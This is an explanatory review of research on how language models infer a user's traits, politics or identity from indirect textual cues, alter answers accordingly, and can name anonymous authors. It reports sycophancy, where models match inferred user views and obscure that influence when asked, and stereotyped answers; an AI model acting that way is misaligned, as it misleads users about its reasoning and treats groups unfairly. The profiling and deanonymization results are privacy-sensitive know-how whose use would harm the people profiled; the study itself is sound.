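# How language models infer who is asking from indirect cues in text, and change their answers

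## What it means for a model to infer who is asking

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces its answer from the text it receives. Besides a question, that text contains clues about the writer, such as their spelling, vocabulary, dialect and the subjects they bring up. Models can sometimes infer a writer's gender, age, education or politics from these clues, and their answers can change depending on what they infer.

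*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an invented example. One person asks "What color is a football?" and another asks "What colour is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, and the British spelling suggests a black and white one. A model that uses this cue gives the two people different answers, though neither mentioned a country. The difference is harmless here because both people get the answer they wanted.

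Changing an answer to suit the asker is harder to justify when the right answer should not depend on who is asking. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real people's past chatbot conversations and added identical questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. In some of these areas, two open models gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, and to women and men, on more than half of the questions.

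### Signal, extraction and effect

The claim that models infer who is asking and change their answers has three parts: the text contains information about its writer, the model extracts that information, and the answer depends on what the model extracted. Each part can be true even if the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can show that text carries information about its writer without using a language model. They need text from writers whose attributes they already know, and a method that predicts those attributes from the text better than chance. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) defines the partisanship of speeches in the US Congress as how easily an observer could infer the speaker's party from a single utterance, and estimates that it is far greater in recent years than in the past.

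Extraction is a claim about a particular model, and researchers can test it in two ways. They can ask the model to guess the attribute, or they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell an author's age. Several mistook register, meaning how formally someone writes, for identity, and three performed at or below chance. A wrong guess doesn't rule out extraction, because the model's activations may contain information that it doesn't report when asked. A probe may detect that information, but can also succeed when the information plays no part in the model's answer.

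To test whether a cue changes a model's answers, researchers usually run a cue swap, an experiment that keeps the question fixed and changes only the hint about the asker. They compare enough pairs to rule out random variation between runs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) does this with medical cases, changing the patient's gender or the style of the language while keeping the clinical content consistent. Models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did.

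Even a clean cue swap shows only that the wording changed the answer, which can happen without the model inferring anything about the user. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), models answered questions less accurately in African American Vernacular English than in standard English with characters altered at random. Poorer comprehension of the dialect could alone explain that result. To test whether an inference about the user changes the answer, an experimenter has to change the model's representation of the user while keeping the text the same. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) attempts this in three small open models. It uses probes to read the inferred attributes, then alters them by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. It reports that the altered beliefs govern which requests the models refuse.

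### Cues, identities and opinions

An indirect cue is a feature of the text, such as a name, dialect, writing style or topic, that correlates with an attribute of the person asking without stating it. An explicit cue states the attribute, as in "I am a conservative Republican."

It also matters whether the text reveals an identity or an opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user believes or wants to hear. A sycophantic model can simply repeat an opinion the user has stated, such as that gun laws are too strict. If the user reveals only an identity, the model must first infer the opinion from what it has learned about people of that kind, which it may get wrong.

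Many real cases mix explicit and indirect cues. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts a persona's opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. An opinion about guns was therefore an explicit statement of the persona's view on guns but only an indirect cue to party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The accounts with Republican-leaning opinions got more answers mentioning "economy" and "local", while the Democratic-leaning ones got more mentioning "democracy" and "global". The evidence is thin (three accounts and a qualitative reading of the replies), but repeating the user's stated views would not produce this pattern, because the questions were on other subjects.

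Results for explicit cues may not hold for indirect ones. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that both kinds of cue led models to make racially stereotyped recommendations, and that the models' replies obscured this influence when users asked about it. However, *Safer for Whom?* (2026) notes in its literature review that names and explicit group labels can produce biases that differ in size and even direction. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had to answer on behalf of a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia how much confidence he had in elections. Its answer when a profile described the man contradicted its answer when it had to infer his perspective from earlier dialogue.

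### How training could produce the behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the text with facts about its writers, but knowing something about a writer helps with the prediction. If a passage contains "colour" and "the tube", the writer is more likely to call their home a "flat" than an "apartment". Training therefore favours a model that learns such patterns. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) similarly argues that any model trained on large corpora is inherently a model of varieties of language.

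How people write is correlated with what they say. On a forum where people write "colour", replies to a question about footballs tend to describe a round ball. A model can therefore respond to a question written in one community's style with the answer that community usually gives, perhaps without a separate step of inferring that the writer is British. These correlations are tendencies of populations, and Kearney and colleagues point out that they vary with time and situation.

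People also adjust to their listeners, which sociolinguists call audience design. According to this theory, speakers shift their style mainly in response to the person they are addressing, and less in response to others within earshot. The theory is about how people say things, whereas the worry about language models is mostly about what they assert.

In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a simple version of this last step, in which the system generates several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that half of all candidates agree with the user,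 that agreement earns slightly more reward, and that the candidates are otherwise equal. The best of four will then agree with the user unless all four disagree, so agreement rises from 50% to about 94%. Real candidates differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

Researchers still disagree about how strong that preference is. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from a rating dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

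Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow that account considerably in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They scored how much the answers in three rating datasets validated the user, then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (an open site where users vote between models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less validating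 one by 2.3.

Human ratings can reward unwarranted agreement, depending on who the raters are and what instructions they get. These figures also concern only claims that users made in the conversation. If agreement earns reward, agreeing with a correctly guessed but unstated view should earn it too, but this is an inference that the rating data do not test.

### Implicit personalization and how to test for it

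Jin and colleagues define implicit personalization as a model inferring something about the user's background from how a question is worded, then fitting its answer to that background. The definition excludes models that only follow a profile they were given. *Tailored to you* (2026) similarly uses "second-order personalising" only for adjustments based on the model's own inferences about a user.

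The formal version is a causal diagram with four variables. The input text *x* determines both its meaning *s* and the background *b* that the model infers. Arrows then run from *s* and from *b* to the response *y*, which gives the diagram the shape of a diamond. A model that ignores the asker has no working arrow from *b* to *y*. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds, *b*₀ and *b*₁, for which

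P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁)).

The "do" means that an experimenter intervenes to set the inferred background instead of just observing it. For example, the experimenter could make the model take the asker for an American, then for a Briton, while keeping everything else the same, and check whether the distribution of answers changes.

Jin and colleagues considered it beyond the interpretability methods of the time to find *b* inside a model and set it directly. Their substitute, which they call indirect intervention, works from the outside:

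1. Choose two backgrounds, such as speakers of American and of British English.
2. Take a text written in the manner of the first background.
3. Rewrite it in the manner of the second, preserving the meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and record the two responses.
5. Repeat with many texts, to obtain a large set of paired responses.

A statistical test then checks whether the pairs differ. For numerical responses, the test compares the average difference with the averages produced by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. For free-text responses, it scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and checks whether the median falls below a preset threshold.

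Jin and colleagues tried the method on three problems. The first used 1,650 questions whose answers differ between Britain and America, and all seven models tested showed implicit personalization. For the second, GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts in African American English and in the error-filled English of a second-language learner. The models wrote essays from these prompts, and an automated scorer graded them. Jin and colleagues report an effect in only one model, Alpaca. This seems to conflict with their own criterion, which requires only a single comparison with a p-value below 0.017. By the p-values they print, six of the seven models would qualify, though the direction of the differences varies between models.

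In the remaining test, the user first stated a belief, for example that the earth is round or that it is flat, and then asked about something else, such as vaccines. Six of eight models were 7 to 9.5 percentage points less accurate after the false belief. However, the cue is a stated opinion, and swapping "round" for "flat" changes the meaning, which the method is supposed to hold fixed.

The main weakness of indirect intervention is that rewriting a prompt can make it harder to understand or lose a nuance, so the answer may change because of *s* rather than *b*. Adding deliberate grammatical errors makes this more likely. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer a different background from the one the experimenter intended, in which case the test understates the effect. They also distinguish whether a model *does* personalize from whether it *can*. A model may identify the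 asker's background but not use it until it is prompted differently.

### How weak cues add up

Single cues are usually weak, but the many cues in a long conversation can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a writer is equally likely to belong to group A or group B, and each message is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone in A as from someone in B. One message moves the odds to 1.5 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 60%. If the messages are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten of them move the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

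Real messages provide less evidence because they are not independent. Someone who writes "colour" ten times has revealed one spelling habit, and the nine repetitions add almost nothing. If ten messages on the same subject contain only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds are 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Multiplying all ten ratios would produce far too much confidence.

Cues also conflict. With seven messages pointing to A and three equally strong ones pointing to B, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. The same person's style also varies with the task. *PromptPrint* (2026) observes that users write shorter and more imperative sentences when they ask for code than when they ask factual questions. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one writer in ten belongs to A, ten independent messages that all point to A yield odds of 6.4 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

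Ratings can reward a model for agreeing with the evaluator, the person whose judgment of an answer becomes the reward. To prevent this, a developer might delete every statement about the evaluator before the model sees the text. This removes the strongest cues but leaves the weak ones. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the user who writes the prompt also casts the vote, so the prompt's wording is still evidence about the evaluator. When someone else rates the answer, the wording is evidence only about the asker. Whether the model can still infer who the evaluator is depends on how many independent cues remain and how well the model uses them.

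## How accurately models read attributes and politics from text

Recognition tests measure how well a model uses such cues by having it guess the attributes of writers whom researchers have already labelled. The share of correct guesses means little by itself. If 80% of the writers in a sample are men, a program that always answers "male" scores 80% without using the text. A good test therefore also reports this majority baseline, the score of a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples, and the score of people who do the same task from the same text, but few tests include all three.

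Many tests report an F1 score instead of accuracy. For a group such as Republicans, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "Republican" guesses that are right) and recall (the share of actual Republicans that the model identifies). Macro F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores. Random guessing between two equally common groups scores about 0.5.

### Personal details from Reddit profiles

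Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran a test that later studies have copied and extended. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled up to eight attributes in each: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Nine models read the comments and gave their three best guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 placed the writer of one illustrative comment, a commuter complaining about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

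GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and lowest for education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). It named the current location correctly in 86.2% of cases, without a list of options. Within the same family, larger models did better. Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

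Staab and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labellers. Two people spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, though part of its speed came from running eight requests at once.

The 85.5% measures agreement with human readers, because the labels are those readers' guesses. The readers could also see the name of each Reddit community and, for hard cases, search the web. If the readers and the model both wrongly took a nurse for a woman, the model's answer would be marked correct. Because the labels came from human readers, the study also has no independent human score to compare with GPT-4's. On a quarter of the data, a second labeller matched 222 of the 246 labels about which both labellers were fairly certain.

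Many of the labels were also easy. The readers rated each one's difficulty from 1 to 5, and 872 of the 1,184 were rated 1 or 2. At level 1, for example, a writer mentions being a PhD student with a Master's degree, and at level 2, someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six. These cues are explicit or nearly so. Staab and colleagues had also restricted the comments to 381 communities where people were likely to reveal something personal, including many devoted to a single city or state. GPT-4 still did well on subtler cases. For five of the attributes, they report its accuracy by difficulty, which falls from 85.0% at the easiest level to 69.2% at the hardest, though the hardest level has only 13 labels.

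Stronger evidence comes from a second dataset, whose labels did not depend on those readers. In the PAN 2018 competition, systems guessed the gender of Twitter users, half of them women, from 100 tweets per user. The best text-only system for English, trained on 3,000 labelled authors, guessed correctly for 82.2% of users. GPT-4 guessed correctly for about 90% with no training for the task. The comparison is not exact, because Staab and colleagues could not get the official test set and tested GPT-4 on a sample of the competition's training data instead.

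### Newer models and chatbot conversations

Other researchers can't repeat the Reddit test exactly. As *SPARC* (2026) notes, the profiles are too sensitive to publish, and one public substitute, SynthPAI, consists of comments by language-model agents playing invented people. Studies of new profiling methods may also keep using an older model to compare methods fairly. *GraphProfiler* (2026), for example, runs its profiling experiments on GPT-4o.

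Two studies that used chatbot conversations instead of forum posts produced quite different results. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed every explicit self-disclosure from users' chat histories and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to guess their age bracket, gender and country. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave conversations to Kimi K2.6, a newer frontier model trained to reason before it answers.

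| Model and attribute | Model's F1 | Majority baseline | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, age | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.6, age | 0.51 | 0.53 | – |
| Kimi K2.6, gender | 0.59 | 0.50 | – |
| Kimi K2.6, education | 0.33 | 0.60 | – |

Llama beat both baselines on every attribute, but on age it barely beat the trained classifier. Kimi beat the majority baseline only on gender and English proficiency. Since Kimi is the more advanced model, the gap probably comes from differences in the conversations and categories the studies used. Scores from different datasets therefore can't show whether newer models are better at inferring attributes.

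Age was hard to infer in both studies, as it was in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Llama typically settled on the right gender and country within the first 5% of a user's messages, the smallest amount the study tried, but needed 70% of them for age. On average, it recognized men after 21% of the messages and women after 37%.

*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) finds a similar spread in a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. 90% of its inferences about the languages a person uses and 80% of those about interests scored high, compared with 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition. A person's languages and interests are usually visible in the conversation itself, so the high figures for them are weak evidence of the model's ability to infer hidden facts.

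### Political party

Party is the attribute most directly relevant to sycophancy, because a model can guess many of someone's opinions from their party. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models identify people's party from posts on two sites.

The first site was Debate.org, where users argue for or against a proposition and can state their party in their profile. The sample had 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, who had written 22,265 arguments. Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from participation in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They drew 1,000 users from each community, choosing only people whose comments there had a positive average score from other members. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from other Reddit communities, and treated all of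 a person's comments in one community as one text. After filtering, 1,992 users remained.

For each text, each model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On a single text, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.619 and 0.534. These scores are above chance but would be of little use for judging an individual. However, GPT-4o did better when it reported more confidence, with an F1 of around 0.5 on its least confident answers and above 0.8 on its most confident ones.

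Lee and colleagues combined the model's guesses about each person. The method that usually worked best was a majority vote among the guesses from only the texts on which the model was most confident about that person. This made GPT-4o's scores much higher, even with texts from outside the "Politics" category.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
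| One text, non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person, from non-political topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person, from political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, the average person had about 21 non-political texts, and the vote used only 2.4 of them. Only a few texts revealed much about the writer's party. A long history therefore helps partly because it is more likely to include one of those texts, not only because many weak cues add up.

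The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, and OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A current model may well do better, since GPT-4o far outperformed the smaller Llama on Reddit, but Kimi's results on conversations are a reason not to assume it.

### Comparison with trained classifiers and people

Conventional classifiers came close to GPT-4o on single texts. On non-political Debate.org arguments, logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, which was not a significant difference. The classifier's score depended partly on a few prolific users, whose habits it could have learned from their other texts. With at most ten texts per user, its score fell to 0.577 and GPT-4o's rose to 0.628. GPT-4o had a larger lead on political texts, scoring 0.711 against 0.623 on Debate.org and 0.776 against 0.659 on Reddit.

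GPT-4o's advantage looks larger when the unit is a person, but part of it comes from the voting method. In this comparison the trained classifiers used a simple majority vote over all of a person's texts. With the same vote, GPT-4o scored 0.642 on non-political Reddit texts and the best classifier 0.619. Using its confidence ratings raised GPT-4o to about 0.69. Lee and colleagues gave the classifiers no such option because they "do not generate confidence scores", yet logistic regression produces a probability that could have served as one. (GPT-4o's scores are lower here than in the table because it judged a fifth of the data at a time, which probably left fewer texts per person.)

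Unlike the classifiers, which needed thousands of labelled texts from the same site, GPT-4o needed none, so anyone who can write a prompt can attempt the same inference. A chatbot talking to a stranger is in the same position as GPT-4o, since nobody has trained it on labelled examples from that person's community.

The study also reports that five of its researchers identified party with a mean accuracy of 0.85, or 0.92 by majority vote. They judged 50 comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, shown with the post titles, to check the Reddit labels. Their accuracy can't serve as a human benchmark for GPT-4o, which had the harder task of judging texts from other communities.

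### Revealing topics and words

The models could infer a person's party almost as well from some nonpolitical topics as from politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 per person from arguments about religion, 0.750 from politics, and just under 0.70 from science and health. Sports, music, fashion and movies revealed less. The ranking of topics was similar for both models (correlations of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit) and across the two sites. Topics tended to reveal more if their texts resembled political ones or if many of the people discussing them also discussed politics.

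To find revealing words, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all texts that contained a given word. Average confidence was low for "penny", "foods" and "car", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", as well as for "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Some of these words are cues simply because one party uses them more. Democrats on Reddit, for example, mentioned Taylor Swift disproportionately often. Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have used what people said about those subjects.

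Some of GPT-4o's success on "non-political" text comes from reading explicit political opinions, which matters for the distinction between identities and opinions. Someone who argues against abortion in a debate filed under "Health" has stated a political opinion, even though the study counts the text as non-political. The Reddit categories were also loose. GPT-4o had sorted the communities by their descriptions, and the non-political ones included r/MarchAgainstNazis (under society), r/climateskeptics (science) and r/AskLibertarians (philosophy).

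Lee and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on half of the users to recognize political texts, then removing whatever it flagged from the other half's non-political texts. GPT-4o's score per person fell from 0.685 to 0.670 on Debate.org and from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit, so it could still detect party without the most obviously political texts. It is uncertain how much of the remaining signal is indirect, especially on Reddit, where the filter was weak (a macro F1 of 0.673 at telling political texts from others) and probably missed many political texts.

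### Guesses from a neutral question

A model can also guess when the text contains almost no clues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) collected 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and removed any with names, pronouns or cultural references. They asked 18 models to infer the asker's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a city, with two options for each attribute, such as "Black" or "White". They counted how often a model picked an option instead of declining, and regarded declining as the only correct response.

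GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed on almost every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models were selective about which attributes they guessed. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but assigned a level of education in over 95% of cases. Size did not explain the differences, since several mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. When models did guess, they mostly described a white, urban, educated and well-off person, usually male.

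The prompt encouraged guessing. It told the models to look for clues and "decide on the best options", and didn't offer "unknown" as an option. When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guessing fell sharply, and most of the remaining guesses were about education. The high rates therefore show how models respond when asked to guess, but not whether a model forms the same guess while answering a question about cruises.

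If a model guesses "white, urban, male" whatever the question, it is using a default and inferring nothing from the text. Guesses about race and location came close to this pattern, while guesses about gender varied more with the topic. Models attributed software, finance and cybersecurity questions to men, and questions about caregiving, teaching or planning a trip to women. These guesses are stereotypes, but they could also be correct statistical inferences if more women than men ask the questions that models attribute to women. Panda and colleagues could not check this because their questions had no real askers with known attributes.

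Models know a good deal about such statistics. In another of their experiments, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts from US census records, such as a person's job, age and area, and asked for a missing one. For place of birth, income and sex, GPT-4 nearly matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 records. This knowledge lets a model guess well when the facts are informative, but it produces a stereotype when they are not. A recognition test with real authors can tell the two apart on average, because a model can only beat the majority baseline by using something in the text. Even then, its guess about any one person may be unfair or wrong.

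Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guessed gender affects answers. For three models, they compared the answer to the plain question with the answers for a male and a female asker, and report that the plain answer was closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The evidence is weak because the differences are small, for example 0.93 against 0.96 where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", and the numbers may be mislabeled. The paper presents them as distances, but two answers to the same question should be close together, so 0.93 looks more like a similarity score. If the numbers are similarities, the plain answer was closer to the version for the gender the model had not guessed.

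### From test samples to ordinary users

The party scores come from a favourable version of the task. The people in the sample had either announced their party or won approval in a partisan community, and people with weaker or mixed views probably give fewer clues in their writing. Everyone in the sample was a Democrat or a Republican, and the prompt allowed only those two answers, so the model would have had to assign one of these parties even to an independent or someone from outside the United States.

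Labelling people by community membership adds errors that could raise or lower the score. A Democrat whose comments do well in r/Conservative is labelled a Republican, so a correct guess about that person counts as a mistake. Regulars of a partisan community may also share jargon and favourite subjects that other supporters of the party lack, which would make them easier to recognize. Debate.org avoids this problem because its users named their own party, and GPT-4o's scores per person were lower there. The labels may not be the reason, because Debate.org also had fewer texts per person, and its texts were older, dating from 2007 to 2018.

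The balanced samples matter most for what a score means in practice. Let *p* be the share of people who belong to a group, *r* the share of members whom the model recognizes, and *f* the share of non-members whom it wrongly assigns to the group. The precision of its guesses is then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The rarer a group is, the less often a model's positive guesses are right, even if it reads the text equally well. Suppose the model is right about 80% of members and 80% of non-members, which in a balanced sample gives an F1 of 0.8, about what GPT-4o reached on Reddit. If 500 of 1,000 people are members, it correctly identifies 400 and wrongly adds 100, so its precision, the share of its positive guesses that are right, is 80%. If only 100 are members, it finds 80 and wrongly adds 180, and precision falls to 31%. If 10 are members, it finds 8 and wrongly adds 198, and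 precision is 4%.

A model can avoid many of these errors by accounting for the group's rarity and guessing only when the evidence is strong, but it will then miss more members. A guess with 31% precision is still useful, because it raises the probability that the person belongs to the group from 10% to 31%. If the model adjusts its answer only slightly, in line with that probability, members will on average get different answers from everyone else. If it treats the guess as a fact, more than two-thirds of the people it takes for members will get an answer meant for someone else.

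## How often models can name the individual author

Identifying an individual author takes much stronger evidence than identifying an author's political party or age group. Suppose 3,342 people are equally likely to have written a text. If each cue is 1.5 times as likely to come from the true author as from anyone else, it takes about twenty independent cues to raise that author's probability to 50%. Hints of dialect or spelling rarely provide that much evidence. However, a text can contain a few very strong cues, such as a specialized argument that only a handful of people make.

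Recent models can often name the author of a text, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, read 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers, one review at a time, and named the right person for more than half.

### One text and no list of candidates

Desai and colleagues gave each of five models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or writing samples, and no list of possible authors, so a random guess would practically never be right. The researchers told them to give their best answer even if unsure, with the observations that supported it and a confidence between 0 and 1. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) instead gave models a paper's title and abstract and five candidate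 authors, so a random guess would be right one time in five.

The models received the texts through APIs, because other tools can give a model details about the account holder. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written.

The largest dataset consists of reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public, and even the researchers who received the reviews didn't learn who wrote them. No training data could therefore have paired these reviews with their writers. A model that names the author of a published article may have memorized the article and its byline, but it can identify a reviewer here only by connecting the review to other information about that person, such as their published papers.

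The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the result. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access to the reviews as the conference's program co-chair and ran all the experiments on them himself. The other datasets provide a partial check. One contains 398 mostly unpublished reviews that six people wrote for other conferences and workshops. Four of the six co-wrote the study. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 56% of these reviews.

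The remaining four datasets consist of peer reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus can't have seen them in training. This is less certain for Fable 5.2, which came out in November, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026.

### Results by model and kind of text

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the author. For papers, naming any one author counted as correct.

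| Model | ICML reviews | Recent public reviews | Papers | Stories | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4 | 21.4 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7 | 16.9 | 31.7 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

The ICML scores allow for abbreviated first names and for missing or extra middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.1%.

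AI writing explains part of the gap between the ICML reviews, which date from before chatbots were in common use, and the recent ones. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 recent reviews as AI-generated and 571 as human. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the reviews labelled AI-generated and 45.4% of those labelled human.

Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on Reddit, although Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart. Both ran at their default settings for how much to reason before answering, which were high for Fable and medium for Opus. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because Opus scored 55.5% at medium effort and 56.0% at high in a separate test on Reddit accounts at least slightly familiar to it.

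### Familiarity with the writer

The best predictor of whether a model could name the author was its familiarity with that person. Desai and colleagues measured this by giving the model only a person's name or username, asking it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3, and averaging two such ratings. Fable 5.2 named the author of 0% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

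The zero is unsurprising, since a model can hardly produce a name it has never come across. The 76% is more informative, because Fable 5.2 picked the right name that often even though its training data must include a great many machine learning researchers.

Fable 5.2's success at naming ICML reviewers correlated only weakly with ordinary measures of prominence, at 0.13 for the number of papers they had published and 0.11 for citations. The correlation was stronger, at 0.31, with how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This fits the idea that exposure in training matters, but outsiders can't test it directly because the developers don't disclose their training data.

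On Reddit, the model had to give the exact username. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose with the number of posts and comments that the user had made in the same community over the course of a year:

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6 |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9 |

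Results also varied by community. Fable 5.2 named 79% of the authors in r/cpp, which is about the C++ programming language, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. The overall score of 31% counts comments, so users who wrote more of them have more influence on it. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

Another experiment suggests that a model can learn a particular person's writing style, and not only that the person exists. Given only a username and a community, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style, then tried to name the author of each imitation. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. Only Opus judged the imitations, so they might not convince a human reader.

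### Length, reasoning effort and self-citation

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. The samples are small, and the longer stories may have come from better-known writers. The researchers kept only Reddit comments with at least 200 words of the user's own text, which is longer than many questions to a chatbot.

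More reasoning helped most when the author was only slightly familiar to the model. In a test with 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, Fable 5.2 named about 90% of very familiar accounts at every effort level. For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at the maximum. (Desai and colleagues also give the 38% figure as 44%, apparently counting only comments with an answer at both settings.) This group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The model named no unfamiliar accounts until the maximum setting, where it named 8% of them.

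Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of recent public reviews that contained such a citation and 17% of those that didn't, but only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one. The 17% would be higher for human writing alone, because Pangram classified about half of the reviews without a self-citation as AI-generated. Excluding those raised Gemini 4 Argon's score on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%.

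The ICML reviews kept their self-citations. The researchers didn't test how much these contributed, and doing so would have required a change to their ethics approval. If self-citations were as rare there as in the recent reviews (about 7%), they could account for only a small part of the 55%.

### Topic and the rest of the text

A model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on its subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it for two researchers who work on the problem. They also gave it the full text and asked it for the likely junior and senior authors. Opus named at least one author of 12% of the papers from keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

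The abstract was therefore enough for most of the successes. The further gain from the full text could come from its detailed description of methods and its citations of earlier work, rather than from writing style. The researchers removed the reference list but left the citations in the text.

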